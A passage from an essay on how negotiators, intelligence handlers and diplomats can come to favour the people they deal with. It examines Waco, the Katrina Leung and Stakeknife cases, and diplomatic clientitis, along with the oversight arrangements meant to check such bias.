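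There is some evidence that closeness works, though it is less clear-cut than the staircase. Ireland cites success rates of 80 to 95 per cent for negotiation, against a 78 per cent rate of injury or death in armed assaults. Commanders tend to order assaults when talks are failing or someone is about to die, so the comparison overstates what talking achieves. Studies of the conversations themselves give more direct evidence. Taylor and Thomas (2008), whose work Grubb summarises, found that negotiators and subjects matched each other's language more in negotiations that succeeded. But Rogan (2011) found more matching overall in cases that ended in suicide than in those that ended in surrender. He suggests that negotiators may try harder to connect when they think someone is about to die. Both studies linked unstable matching to bad outcomes.

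A negotiator also doesn't have to agree with everything the subject says. Sikveland and colleagues found that negotiators could shift a suicidal person's stance by challenging their reasoning, which goes against older advice to avoid challenges. This matters for capture because it suggests that a negotiator can keep some distance from the subject's view without wrecking the relationship.

The stairway describes only how the negotiator influences the subject. But its lower steps require the negotiator to feel at ease with the subject and see things from his point of view, and Pettigrew and Tropp's findings on contact suggest that these two things are the most likely to change the negotiator's own mind.

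### Why negotiators do not command

Dominick Misino, a retired New York negotiator, put the rule in giant type in his course workbook, which Nelson quotes: "Commanders do not negotiate and negotiators do not command." The booklet *Hostage Negotiation* likewise advises senior officers who will probably make the decisions not to act as the main negotiator.

Several of the reasons for this concern bargaining. A negotiator who can't approve a demand can bring back a refusal without seeming responsible for it. Fuselier recommends saying "I'll try to get my boss to go along with this", and later reporting failure with regret. Police Magazine tells officers to present themselves as helpful mediators who relay answers from superiors. Going back to the boss also takes time, which usually helps because people get tired and hungry, calm down and start to expect less. Nelson calls bureaucracy a friend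 for this reason. If the commander were on the phone, the man in the shop would know he was talking to someone who could say yes, and would take every delay as a refusal.

These reasons would hold even if no negotiator had ever grown fond of a hostage-taker, so the rule's popularity is weak evidence that capture is common.

Other reasons do concern the negotiator's judgement. Nelson explains Misino's rule by saying that the primary negotiator is "in the fight" and can lose sight of the wider situation. Fuselier forbids negotiating alone because the negotiator needs other people's views to judge progress without bias. He also keeps the psychologist out of the talks so that at least one member of the team stays uninvolved. Fuselier wants negotiators to have "total commitment to the negotiation approach". That commitment helps a negotiator keep talking through the night, but it makes him the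 wrong person to decide whether talking has failed, whatever he feels about the hostage-taker.

The bargaining technique may make the judgement problem worse. A negotiator who promises to try to persuade his boss must argue the man's case to keep his word. The experiments on saying and believing, and on students who argued an assigned side, suggest that arguing the case will leave him somewhat more convinced of it.

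New York also separates the roles to protect the officers who might have to shoot. Jack Cambria, who commanded the city's team after McGowan, won't let tactical officers negotiate, because an officer could build a relationship with a suicidal man and then have to kill him when he raised a gun. A commander who had negotiated would face a similar conflict if he had to order the assault.

Noesner's 1999 guidance, *Negotiation Concepts for Commanders*, focuses more on keeping commanders from interfering. It presents rapport, influence and tactical containment as parts of one process.

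### Stockholm syndrome, in hostages and in negotiators

People who worry about captured negotiators often use the term Stockholm syndrome. It comes from a bank robbery in Stockholm in August 1973, when two men held four bank employees for six days. Ressler's *Army Hostage Negotiations*, written after the US Army issued rules on the subject in 1978, describes how the captives came to call themselves and the robbers "we". One hostage scolded the police by telephone, saying that if the hostages died it would be because of police blunders. When the robbers surrendered, the hostages shielded them.

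The first part of Fuselier's article in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (June 1981) defines Stockholm syndrome as one or more of the following: hostages' positive feelings towards their captors, hostages' negative feelings towards the authorities, and captors' positive feelings towards their hostages. He advises police to encourage it, for instance by asking the captor to find out the hostages' names and medical needs, because a captor finds it harder to kill someone he has come to know. But the syndrome also makes information from the hostages unreliable. They may misdescribe the weapons or argue for the captor.

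Fuselier thought in 1981 that the syndrome was likely to appear unless the captor abused or isolated the hostages, while Ireland calls it rare. Neither gives figures for these claims. The most useful count comes from the FBI's database of hostage and barricade incidents. Fuselier wrote in 1999 that it held more than 1,200 incidents and that 92 per cent of the victims reportedly showed no sign of the syndrome. Police filled in the database's reports, and many of the incidents were short or involved families, so the figure is weaker evidence about strangers held together for a week. It still suggests that the syndrome is an exception, even under a broad definition.

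Some of what police count as a symptom may also be sensible. Ireland cites an estimate that 75 per cent of casualties in hostage incidents come from the rescue attempt. A hostage who has read that figure could fear a police assault more than the gunman without having identified with him.

Ressler warns that negotiators can also develop something like Stockholm syndrome. After hours or days of talks, a negotiator may feel that he must get the hostage-taker out alive at all costs, and may even put the hostage-taker's life before the hostages'. The comparison with hostages is loose, because Ressler himself says the syndrome grows out of fear of death, followed by gratitude to the captor for letting one live. The negotiator is outside, usually on the telephone, and can go home. If he sides with the hostage-taker, a better explanation is the ordinary effect of listening to someone and arguing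 his case.

Ressler describes a real case from Cleveland in 1975, in which an FBI agent negotiated for 22 hours with a career criminal who was holding about a dozen people in a bank. Each man came to express concern for the other's life. After the last hostage had left, the robber said he would surrender only if the agent came into the vault alone. Normal procedure was to make him throw out his gun and back out with his hands up, but the agent walked in and found a loaded .357 Magnum pointing at his chest. After some moments the robber lowered it. He later said he had thought of killing the agent and then himself, but had decided the agent was "an O.K. guy". The two men later exchanged letters and Christmas cards, and a painting by the robber hung over the agent's fireplace.

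This comes close to capture, because the agent's trust went beyond what he knew and changed what he did. But he risked his own life after the hostages were safe, and Ressler doesn't suggest that he misled his superiors or that a slanted report led a commander to the wrong decision.

McGowan does admit, half in jest, to misleading commanders. When chiefs pressed him to say how long a siege would last, he made up an FBI average of ten to twelve hours so that they would be patient with his method. Most sieges ended in two or three, and one chief congratulated him on beating the FBI. A commander who relied on the false figure could have planned badly. The deception wasn't capture, though, and no test for sympathy with the hostage-taker would have caught it.

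McGowan says that tactical officers see negotiators as siding with "the bad guy", and that colleagues have called negotiators social workers and sob sisters. These accusations are poor evidence because they come from people who favour another method. Nobody appears to have published a count of negotiators whose reports drifted towards the hostage-taker, or to have compared what negotiators told commanders with recordings of the calls. The recordings needed for such a study exist, and researchers already use them to study language. For now, the evidence consists of warnings, suspicions and one story from Cleveland. That is too little to say that capture is rare, but it also doesn't justify treating a negotiator's plea for more time as a sign of capture.

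### Waco

The best-documented failure was of the opposite kind. On 28 February 1993, near Waco, Texas, federal agents tried to search the home of the Branch Davidians, a religious group led by David Koresh. Four agents and several Davidians died in the gun battle that broke out. The FBI then surrounded the building for 51 days, with Jeffrey Jamar as on-scene commander. Gary Noesner, who later wrote the guidance for commanders, coordinated the negotiators for roughly the first half of the siege.

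The negotiators wanted to build trust and reward cooperation. Over the siege 35 people came out, 21 of them children. But the commanders were increasing the pressure, sometimes right after people had left. On 12 March two people left, and that night Jamar had the electricity cut off. On 21 March seven more left, and the FBI responded that night by playing loud music at the building. The negotiators objected that this punished the Davidians for cooperating and made the negotiators' assurances look worthless. The last Davidian to leave before the final day came out on 23 March. On 19 April the FBI pumped tear gas into the building, a fire broke out, and more than 70 people died, many of them children.

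The official reviewers agreed there had been a rift, but not on how much it mattered. The Justice Department's report of October 1993 detailed the negotiators' complaints. Edward Dennis, a former senior official whom the department asked to evaluate the FBI's conduct, praised the bureau's restraint and did not fault the commanders for how they balanced talks and pressure. Alan Stone, a Harvard psychiatrist on the department's panel of outside experts, concluded that the commanders had given too little weight to their own negotiators and behavioural specialists, and that the pressure may have helped bring on the ending. In 1994 the FBI put its negotiators and tactical team into a single organisation, the Critical Incident Response Group.

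Nobody can know whether patience would have worked. Koresh had promised to come out early in the siege and then stayed inside, so the commanders had reason to doubt what he told the negotiators. The departures may also have stopped because everyone willing to leave had gone. But capture is a poor explanation for the negotiators' advice. In early March FBI behavioural analysts, whose job was to assess Koresh rather than win his trust, also warned that more pressure could end in deaths. Their agreement is much like a pass on the independent-reader test, but the commanders kept up the pressure anyway.

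Commanders at Waco also broke the spirit of one of Fuselier's rules. He had written that the commander should always tell the team leader about an action beforehand, because otherwise the negotiator may have no explanation that satisfies the hostage-taker. At Waco the negotiators often knew what was coming and argued against it, but advance warning was not enough, because they still had to explain actions that contradicted what they had been telling the people inside.

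### The price of separation

Separating the roles lets a negotiator be warm. He can tell the man in the shop that he wants him to live, and mean it, because someone else is weighing that man's life against the lives of the two employees. It also ensures that the commander hears from the tactical leader before deciding. If the negotiator has become too sympathetic to the man, he can influence the decision only through at least one other person who hasn't spent the night on the phone.

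The same arrangement means that negotiators make promises other people must keep. Two men who had shot at police in Brooklyn were afraid of being booked there, so Louden's team agreed to take them to Manhattan. After they surrendered, the duty officer asked Louden if he really had to do it. Louden insisted, but as a request rather than an order. In a North Carolina prison siege, the authorities promised to move an inmate to another prison, drove him to its gate and then took him back, because nobody had said he could stay. Louden calls this dangerous because the next hostage-taker may hear about it and refuse to believe a negotiator who is telling the truth.

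Sometimes the police need the negotiator himself to betray the hostage-taker's trust. If the commander orders an assault, Fuselier expects the negotiator to keep the hostage-taker talking, pretend to grant his demands, or draw him to a window where a marksman can shoot him. Fuselier concedes that this may be emotionally hard after hours of building rapport. A hostage could die if the negotiator hesitates, so commanders have reason to find out beforehand whether he will do it. But one would also expect hesitation from a negotiator who had built rapport well.

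A commander can be well informed only if the negotiator's information and advice reach him intact. In 1999 Louden surveyed American police agencies with at least 100 officers and found that in 56 per cent of those that replied, the negotiators belonged to the tactical team. He warns that commanders may then receive filtered advice, because the case for waiting reaches them through officers who specialise in forced entry. This arrangement mainly makes it harder for the negotiator's advice to reach the commander, though the department may believe that it guards against a negotiator who sympathises too much with the hostage-taker. Fuselier recommended in 1981 that the negotiation team leader report directly to the commander, which avoids this problem and has almost no drawbacks.

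## Supervising a handler over years: intelligence case officers and their sources

Most sieges end within a day, but an intelligence officer may handle the same source for ten or twenty years. No commander can supervise in person for that long, so the service has to rely on people who check the handler's reports, sometimes overrule him, and keep doing so even after years without trouble.

A case officer finds someone with access to secrets, works out what might persuade that person to talk, and recruits them. The two then meet regularly in secret. At each meeting the handler asks questions, listens to complaints, hands over money and sets the next tasks. Afterwards he writes up the meeting, and his service circulates a version that hides where the information came from, so most readers know neither the source nor the handler. He also looks after the source's safety, since the source may go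 to prison or die if the other side finds out. The word "agent" refers to the handler in the FBI but to the source in British usage.

Case officers warn one another against "falling in love with your source". The phrase usually describes a handler who has put years into a source, owes part of his reputation to the source's reports, and now finds an innocent explanation for whatever doesn't fit. His superiors can develop the same bias, because a good source also makes a squad or a headquarters desk look good. The Katrina Leung case is the best-known example because it involved a real affair, but this also makes it misleading in some ways, since the warning is seldom about romance.

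### Eighteen years with one handler

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI's Handling and Oversight of FBI Asset Katrina Leung* (2006) recounts that the bureau began investigating Leung, a Los Angeles businesswoman, as a possible Chinese spy in February 1981 and closed the case that November without interviewing her. James J. Smith, a respected agent on the Los Angeles squad that dealt with China, reopened it in August 1982. He found her forthcoming, and by December he had recruited her as a source. The Inspector General found nothing inadequate in his vetting. His affair with Leung began in August 1983.

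In 1984 Leung started travelling to China as a double agent. The FBI wanted Chinese intelligence officers to recruit her so that she could report on them, and China's Ministry of State Security did recruit her. A double agent has to talk to the other side and give it something, so it was hard to judge her loyalty from contacts that would have incriminated an ordinary source.

For several years, checks on her went well. She passed polygraph tests in September 1984 and January 1986 on whether she had hidden contacts with Chinese intelligence or lied to the FBI. A Chinese defector confirmed much of her reporting, and the CIA thought well of it. After the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, she went to China and brought back political news when almost none was getting out. But in late 1987 she had made an odd request, asking an official at the Chinese consulate in San Francisco to call her from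 a pay phone. The FBI agent who looked into this dropped the matter after learning that she was a source, and nobody recorded why she had wanted the call.

The serious warnings began in June 1990, when the FBI learned that Leung had told Chinese officials about a secret technical operation, including its location, and about parts of a classified counterintelligence programme. A unit chief at headquarters questioned Smith, who replied that Leung couldn't have revealed the programme because he had not known about it himself. The unit chief accepted this and did not ask how Leung knew about the technical operation. Messages about the matter went into several files, but almost none went into Leung's.

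In April 1991 the FBI learned that Leung was using an alias to talk to a Chinese intelligence officer and had disclosed details of current FBI operations. Headquarters called a meeting, where an analyst advised keeping her because he thought the bureau was gaining far more from her than it was giving away. He knew nothing of the 1990 disclosures and had not heard the full extent of the new ones. The managers agreed with him and left Smith to deal with the problem. Nobody asked where Leung had got the information, and Smith admitted years later that it came from him.

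Smith did confront her. According to his notes, she said that China had discovered her work for the FBI in 1990 and forced her to cooperate. He told her that she would have to take a polygraph test, and she refused. He reported none of this, telling headquarters only that he had resolved the matter. After three or four months of caution, he treated her as before.

Another source reported in 1992 that China had a double agent working in the FBI, a woman named Katrina. An inexperienced agent in Los Angeles left the name out of his message to headquarters, which then sent Smith and an analyst to question the source. Smith's account made clear that the allegation concerned Leung, but it also described the source as a liar and a misogynist, and headquarters let the matter drop.

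Between 1990 and 1996 Leung's case had four first-line supervisors at headquarters and three in Los Angeles, and Smith was the only person who knew the whole case. One headquarters supervisor grew suspicious. He put his doubts in a note attached only to headquarters' copy of a document, and in 1995 he asked an analyst to review Leung's file, but he transferred before the analyst had finished. The analyst discovered that Leung had not taken a polygraph test for ten years, although Smith had led his superiors to believe that she had taken one recently, and drafted an instruction to test her within six months. The next supervisor thought headquarters could not give a field office such an order and changed it to a suggestion, which Smith ignored.

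Smith became head of the squad in 1996 and kept Leung as his own source. In the spring of 2000 the FBI heard that she was a Chinese agent with a source of her own inside the bureau. A section chief at headquarters who had once supervised Smith in Los Angeles immediately told him. Smith retired that November without an interview or a polygraph. By then the FBI had paid Leung over $1.7 million for services and expenses. It began investigating her only in May 2001, and Smith only in January 2002.

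Neither was convicted of espionage. Smith pleaded guilty to making a false statement to the FBI. A judge dismissed the original charges against Leung because of misconduct by the prosecutors, and she later admitted lying to the FBI and filing a false tax return.

### What the affair explains

The affair explains much of Smith's silence. He told investigators he had feared that an inquiry into Leung's disclosures would expose the relationship and end his career. Smith is a poor example of capture because he knew he was misleading headquarters. But he also said that Leung had seemed too important to drop and that he had believed he could win back her loyalty, reasons that a handler with no affair to hide could easily have given.

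Most of Smith's supervisors did not know about the affair, so it does not explain why they deferred to him. They did so because he had a fine record, knew China better than they did and had been there longer. Official policy encouraged this deference. In a 1995 report, headquarters praised its own decentralised approach, which required managers not to interfere with field offices and to say "yes" to them unless they had a specific reason to refuse. Even without the affair, headquarters would have asked Smith to find out whether Leung was betraying him, although he had built his reputation on her.

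Some colleagues came close to discovering Smith's affair with Leung, but their deference to him helped it continue. In 1984 Smith was leading the investigation of Richard Miller, an FBI agent who was having an affair with a Soviet agent. Smith's supervisor asked him in passing whether he was doing the same with Leung, and believed him when he said no. In March 1992 a later supervisor went to Los Angeles airport to surprise Smith on his return from London and saw Leung there too. Customs records show that the two had been on the same flight. The supervisor told nobody, and the Inspector General concluded that she depended on Smith too much to confront him.

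William Cleveland, another well-regarded FBI agent, also had a sporadic affair with Leung, but he worked in San Francisco and was not her handler. He said that she never asked him for information and that he gave her none, and he passed a polygraph test in which he denied giving sensitive information to a foreign service. Smith treated her almost as a member of his squad and consulted her about its cases. If Cleveland was telling the truth, Smith's years of working with Leung did more than their affair to make him share information with her. This inference relies heavily on Cleveland's own account, and he had strong reason to play down what happened.

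Managers have to defer to experts to some degree, since they employ them for their greater knowledge. But once an allegation concerned Smith's own source, the FBI should have had someone else resolve it, however good his record was.

### Stakeknife

The FBI left one handler in place for 18 years. The British Army changed its handlers every few years and still ended up protecting a source who took part in murders.

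Stakeknife was the code name of a British Army agent inside the Provisional IRA's Internal Security Unit, which hunted, interrogated and often killed suspected informers. The Army recruited him in the late 1970s, and he reported into the 1990s. Operation Kenova, an independent police inquiry into the case, started in 2016 under Jon Boutcher and finished under Sir Iain Livingstone. Many people believe Stakeknife was Freddie Scappaticci, who died in 2023, but the British government would not let the inquiry confirm it.

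Operation Kenova's *Kenova Final Report* (2025) describes a unit the Army created solely to run the agent Stakeknife. Its members called their secure office "the Rat Hole". Stakeknife had his own telephone line, which the Army staffed day and night, and in his busiest decade he met his handlers every seven or eight days on average. Investigators recovered 3,517 intelligence reports the Army had attributed to him. Some were a single line about a man seen in a bar, but many were valuable.

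Most of Stakeknife's handlers stayed one to four years, and the longest-serving did seven with a year's break. Late in his career he asked for two of his long-term handlers back, and the Army refused. The Army was much stricter about rotating handlers than the FBI. But each new handler joined an office that existed only for Stakeknife, among colleagues who had no other source to compare him with, so rotation probably brought in little fresh judgement.

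Stakeknife was often frank with his handlers about his own crimes, and they wrote down what he told them. In one case he gave them the date, time and place of a planned abduction and named the interrogators. The Army did not pass this to Special Branch, the police intelligence department, until after the IRA had murdered the victim. In another case Special Branch heard of a plan to lure a man across the border and made no attempt to warn him. The Army marked its reports so that nobody could act on them without asking it first, and Special Branch officers told investigators that these markings had stopped them from acting. Former Army personnel replied that using the intelligence was a job for the police. According to *Final Report*, a summary on Operation Kenova's website, the files Kenova sent to prosecutors implicated Stakeknife in 14 murders and the abduction of 15 other people. None of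 the files led to a prosecution.

The reports from Stakeknife's handlers were often good enough to act on. Unlike Smith, who withheld information from his superiors, these handlers told theirs a great deal, but the organisation as a whole failed to use it to save people.

#### Loyalty or calculation

Handlers twice took Stakeknife out of Northern Ireland on holiday while the police wanted him for conspiracy to murder and false imprisonment. They flew him on military aircraft and gave him military identification. MI5, the domestic security service, knew about it. In the 1990s Army officers also discussed a farewell dinner for him, including a guest list and a likely venue, but investigators found no evidence that it took place.

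In paragraph 9.59 (page 57) of its final report, Operation Kenova gives its view that the checks on Stakeknife failed because of "an apparent perverse sense of loyalty" to him, which let him go on committing serious crimes. Kenova does not attribute this loyalty to MI5, or to any other agency or person by name. The word "apparent" indicates that Kenova inferred the loyalty from what people did.

A colder motive, the wish to keep a useful source, could explain nearly all of this behaviour, though it explains the dinner least well. The Army regarded Stakeknife as exceptionally valuable and used flattery and money to keep him. Handlers told him that if he stopped, "the loss would be felt throughout the intelligence world", and the Army offered him lump sums of tens of thousands of pounds. The handlers also criticised him, calling his behaviour cavalier when an attempt to resettle him in Great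 Britain failed. Northern Ireland's public prosecutor observed that the officers who arranged the holidays had their superiors' authority, and that senior people in the Army unit, MI5 and Special Branch all knew that the unit was still meeting a wanted man.

Whether the calculation was a good one depends on what Stakeknife achieved. For years people claimed that he had saved hundreds of lives. Boutcher (2024), in *Operation Kenova*, the inquiry's interim report, put the number between high single figures and low double figures. That estimate leaves out the people who died because the Army kept him in place. Those deaths probably outnumber the lives he saved, as JURIST's *UK top spy in IRA probably cost more lives than he saved* (2024) reported at the time. Anyone counting lives saved has to guess what would otherwise have happened, but that uncertainty hardly explains the gap between about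 ten and several hundred. An officer who believed the larger figure could have protected Stakeknife without feeling any loyalty to him.

MI5 had early reasons to doubt Stakeknife's value. It noted that the police had called him "an unreliable, mercenary petty criminal" and that many of the plans he reported seemed to come to nothing. Yet Operation Kenova found no evidence that anyone in MI5 raised concerns about him with more senior people, although the Army unit's commander briefed MI5's chief representative in Northern Ireland every four to six weeks. Former members of the unit, including some of Stakeknife's own handlers, also moved into the MI5 posts that advised the Army on running sources. They knew the work well, but they were not the strangers that an independent-reader test calls for.

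### Separating the handler from the controller

British law now divides responsibility for a secret source. Under section 29 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, a public body that uses one must give one person day-to-day responsibility for dealing with the source and for the source's security and welfare. Another person, whom the police call the controller, must have general oversight of how the source is used, and someone must keep a record of that use. When a source reports a planned killing, the controller, who has not spent the past three years reassuring the source, has to ask what the service will do about it.

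The Army already had people it called controllers in the 1980s, but in 1988 the commanding officer reorganised the unit and made the controllers' cell at headquarters Stakeknife's primary handler. Something similar happened in Los Angeles when Smith became head of his squad and kept Leung as his source, which the Inspector General called atypical for the FBI. Each service let the same people run the source and supervise the work, though neither had decided to do without oversight. The British statute forbids this by requiring "another person" to supervise, which is probably its most useful feature.

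It is hard to say how well the law has worked. In the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee's *Operation Kenova* (2026), a transcript of evidence to MPs, Livingstone said he would expect today's services to stop using a source who behaved like Stakeknife. Boutcher, by then head of the Northern Ireland police, agreed. The UK government also points to significant reforms in how its agencies handle sources. Both men know the subject well, but their expectation is hard to check. The press did not name Stakeknife's alleged identity until 2003, about 25 years after the Army recruited him, so a similar failure under the new law might not be public yet. Livingstone added that services may not have learned every lesson about sources who have been in place for years.

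The two cases also complicate the usual advice to rotate people. In Los Angeles the supervisors kept changing while the handler stayed, so each new supervisor had to learn about Leung from Smith. In Belfast the handlers changed but the unit stayed the same. It seems better to change the handler from time to time but keep the controller long enough to remember old warnings. It also seems better to have the controller oversee several sources, so his standing doesn't depend on any one of them. This is an inference from two disasters, and services that rotated people without trouble have had no reason to publish their experience.

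### Witnesses and adverse reports

FBI rules required two agents to witness every payment to a source. The rule was obviously meant to stop a handler from pocketing the money, but it also put a second person in the room. In April 1990, two months before the first serious warning about Leung, headquarters allowed Smith to pay her alone. He kept doing so without renewing the permission until 1999, when a superior noticed and told him to apply again. Headquarters gave him another blanket exemption and asked no questions. Other agents witnessed some payments, but Smith usually met Leung alone, and he often failed to bring a colleague to debriefings.

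A regular second agent might never have discovered the affair, but headquarters would have had someone other than Smith to ask about Leung in 1991. The second person should preferably come from outside the handler's own team, since a whole office of people knew Stakeknife and none of them stopped what was happening.

The Inspector General also recommended a separate section in each source's file for warnings, adverse reports and anomalies. With such a section, the analyst at the 1991 meeting could have read about the 1990 disclosures before advising the FBI to keep Leung. A year later, headquarters staff who were new to the China programme could have seen the records from both years. One report about a double agent may have an innocent explanation, but three in about two years, not all from the same place, are much harder to explain away. The section ought to record who resolved each warning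 and on what evidence. Otherwise, three warnings marked only "resolved" might have reassured a new supervisor reading Leung's file.

Records also have to survive. The Police Service of Northern Ireland states that, sometime between the early 2000s and 2016, the Ministry of Defence destroyed original documents about Stakeknife, including two files of forms that recorded meetings with his handlers. Their absence weakened the case investigators could put to prosecutors.

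In 2013 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General checked what the FBI had done about its 11 recommendations from the Leung review. The bureau had fully carried out five of them. It now kept records of file reviews indefinitely, reinvestigated the backgrounds of long-term sources, ran annual ethics training, conducted counterintelligence polygraphs and prohibited blanket exemptions from its rules. Seven years on, it had still not finished six others:

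- continuing headquarters' validation reviews and giving them enough resources;
- creating the section for adverse reports;
- making supervisors sign that they had read that section;
- having other agents meet the source frequently;
- limiting how long one agent could handle a source;
- recording every document passed to the source and every matter discussed.

The FBI accepted the steps needed to complete the unfinished items, which include most of the ones that would have kept Smith from being the only person who understood Leung's case. It seems easier for an organisation to add training and tests than to come between a successful handler and his source.

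### Asset validation

Asset validation means checking, independently of the handler, whether a source is genuine, reliable and under control. After the Leung case, the FBI set up three-part reviews in which the handler assesses the source, analysts evaluate what the source has produced, and counterintelligence staff look for signs that the source is working for someone else. The handler's assessment is useful, but the other two parts provide a check that doesn't depend on his opinion.

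Checking whether a source's reports are true is not enough. Much of what Leung told the FBI was accurate, and a hostile service may be willing to give away true information if it gets something better in return.

The CIA learned this from a source it called GTPROLOGUE, about whom it has since published a study. He was Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB officer who offered his services to the CIA's chief in Moscow in the late 1980s but was working for the KGB all along. The CIA had recently lost many of its Soviet sources and badly wanted to know why. To explain how the KGB had caught them, Zhomov supplied material that pointed away from Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who had sold their names. In 1990 the CIA prepared to smuggle Zhomov out of the Soviet Union, but he never turned up.

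Zhomov was a real KGB officer with access to secrets, so checking his identity and position would not have exposed him. A reviewer would have had to ask who gained if the CIA believed him. The CIA had very little personal contact with him, so his appeal can't have come from long friendship with a handler. A service can become attached to a source's information even when it hardly knows the source. Zhomov offered an explanation that did not require a traitor among the CIA's own staff, which must have been a relief to hear.

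Little public evidence shows how well validation works. By December 2005, according to the Inspector General, the FBI had completed several dozen full reviews of its China sources, starting with the longest-running and most problematic. The reviewers recommended closing fewer than 10 per cent of these sources over doubts about control and reliability. Nearly all the sources may have been sound, or the reviewers may have been too lenient. Leung would probably have passed such a review in 1989. Checking the reviewers' judgments would require knowing the truth about at least some of the sources by other means.

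Money is a problem too. In September 2013 the FBI told the Inspector General that budget constraints were among its reasons for planning to reorganise the whole validation process. A review that finds nothing wrong is easily mistaken for wasted effort, particularly when the same staff could be reading new intelligence.

Leung may have been telling the truth when she passed polygraphs in 1984 and 1986. The firm evidence of unauthorised disclosures dates from 1990, and she told Smith that China had coerced her only from that year. The FBI's mistake was to keep counting those passes in her favour for more than a decade. Her refusal to take another test in 1991 was more informative than either pass, but only Smith knew about it. A controller who had ordered the test himself would have learned of the refusal at once.

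### The cost of suspicion

Handlers object, with good reason, that a service that keeps checking its sources will lose good ones. Boutcher accepts that recruiting and keeping sources depends on trust, confidence and assurances of secrecy. Someone who risks their life to meet one officer may take it badly when a stranger turns up instead, or when the service asks for yet another polygraph. Each extra person who learns a source's name could also give it away. In an extreme case, the CIA suspected that Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, was a plant, and locked him up for about three years before deciding that he was genuine.

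An accusation against a source can also be malicious or mistaken, and a hostile service could ruin a good source by arranging for someone to denounce her. In August 2000 the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division declined to investigate Leung over the new allegations because he thought sources were accusing each other, which does happen. But the Inspector General noted that Leung had not accused her accuser, and that the official had not taken the steps needed to find out whether the allegation was true.

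The objection is much weaker against checks that the source never sees. In 1990 someone could have asked Smith how Leung knew about the technical operation, or compared her disclosures with the cases he was working on, without Leung knowing. A service can start by reviewing the file, and use a polygraph or bring in an unfamiliar officer only if it finds a reason to. The handler may still resent a hidden inquiry if he hears of it, but the service can repair that more easily than it can replace a source who has quit.

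Sometimes a service already knows about its source's crimes. Gavin Robinson, a member of the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee, suggested to Livingstone that Stakeknife was valuable because of his place in the unit that killed informers. If he had stopped taking part, his colleagues would have asked why, and he would soon have been of little use. Livingstone agreed that every well-placed source presents some version of this problem. He did not think recruiting Stakeknife had been a mistake. He thought the failure came later, as Stakeknife rose through the IRA and nobody asked whether he had gone too far. Boutcher added that while the Army was protecting Stakeknife, the IRA was torturing and murdering people who had been informing for other agencies, a harm that the argument about losing good sources tends to leave out.

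## Judging reports from a post abroad: diplomats and clientitis

An intelligence service worries when a handler and a source become friends, but a foreign ministry wants its ambassador to be on friendly terms with the host government, because he can do little if its ministers won't see him. Critics have long complained that diplomats end up defending the host government as if it were a client. They call this *clientitis*, or sometimes localitis or "going native". In a typical story, an embassy officer starts by explaining why the host government has jailed an opposition leader, and a year later he is justifying it.

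The idea of clientitis may go back to the nineteenth century, when many small missions relied on expatriates who had lived abroad for decades and had weak ties to the country they represented. Modern diplomats hear from home every day, but their ordinary duties still give them reasons to favour the host country.

A harsh report can cost an ambassador his access. In 2019 Kim Darroch, the British ambassador in Washington, resigned after a newspaper published cables in which he had called Donald Trump's administration inept. Learning a language can also tie a diplomat to a region. In *The Arabists*, Robert Kaplan alleges that clientitis became especially common among American diplomats in the Middle East. Arabic takes years to learn and is useful in many capitals, so an officer who learned it could spend a whole career among Arab governments.

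Long acquaintance with the host government may contribute most to clientitis. Embassy staff hear the host's reasons and then explain them to their own capital, which is close to what Spamann's students did when they argued an assigned side. Lindsey's *Essays on Information and Conflict* (2016) quotes Barry Rubin, who thinks that close contact convinces American diplomats that the host government is an asset to the United States, and that they then come to sympathise with its positions. On his account, they are still trying to serve their own country and would find an accusation of disloyalty absurd.

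### Warnings, short tours and GLOP

The US State Department warns new ambassadors about clientitis in training, and it moves its officers every two or three years partly to prevent it. The experiments on assigned roles give little reason to expect the warning to help much. Short tours at least limit the friendships and reputation an officer can build in one capital, though his next post may be in the same region.

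During Henry Kissinger's years in the Nixon administration, the department tried to close that gap with the Global Outlook Program, known as GLOP. It sent officers to regions outside their specialisation, so an Arabist might go to Latin America. Such postings weaken regional expertise, because the Arabist stops using his Arabic and the officer who replaces him in Cairo may not speak it.

GLOP could even have made some reports more favourable to the host. A newcomer who doesn't speak the language depends on interpreters and on people who speak English, many of whom are officials or have done well under the existing government. He also knows less that he could use to check what the foreign minister tells him. Nobody appears to have measured whether the programme reduced clientitis or how much knowledge was lost because of it, so the arguments for and against it both rest on reasoning like this.

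Anatoly Dobrynin, Soviet ambassador in Washington for nearly 25 years, dealt with the problem differently. His memoir says that he went back to Moscow as often as he could to keep up with the people who ran Soviet policy. The long posting preserved his knowledge of America, and the trips maintained his ties at home. However, an ambassador would be unlikely to admit in a memoir that he had gone native.

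### Evidence beyond anecdote

Much of the evidence people cite for clientitis consists of accusations. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, has used the term to disparage the State Department's whole culture. In 2003 Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, accused the Foreign Service of a "deliberate and systematic effort to undermine Bush's foreign policy". Both men disagreed with the policies many diplomats preferred, and a diplomat can oppose a president's policy without having been captured.

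Scholars of the American foreign service find that its officers tend to identify with foreign viewpoints, according to Lindsey. Some diplomats have gone further. Spokojny (2023) recounts in *Review Essay 516* that David Ormsby-Gore, the British ambassador in Washington in the early 1960s, grew so close to President Kennedy that he regularly withheld vital information from his own government during the Cuban missile crisis. Ministers in London would have had trouble noticing, since the reports they did receive could all have been true.

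The best evidence that diplomats can avoid clientitis comes from the roughly 250,000 State Department cables that WikiLeaks began publishing in 2010. Many show ambassadors writing bluntly about their hosts. The embassy in Tunis reported that people often called the president's extended family a quasi-mafia. The ambassador to Mexico resigned in 2011 after his embassy's leaked criticism of the Mexican army angered Mexico's president. Mary Thompson-Jones, a former diplomat who wrote a book about the cables, describes a good reporter as one who carries out instructions from Washington and still tells officials there things they may not want to hear.

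These cables make it hard to believe that clientitis is normal among American diplomats. They are weaker evidence that it is rare, because newspapers picked the most striking ones. An embassy can also ridicule a president and still argue, against the evidence, that his government deserves more aid. A proper test, which nobody seems to have done, would compare a random sample of embassy assessments with later events and with what analysts who had never served in the country wrote at the time.

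Anthony Lake, a former diplomat who later became President Clinton's national security adviser, accepts in his book *Somoza Falling* that clientitis is a danger. But he warns that reflexive accusations of it can deter officers from giving policymakers accurate analysis. Suppose an officer learns that a government Washington dislikes is more popular than Washington believes. If he expects colleagues to say that he has gone native, he may leave that out or mention it only late in the report. The policymaker then receives a report that agrees with what he already thought, and has no reason to doubt it.

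### Dacca and Islamabad, 1971

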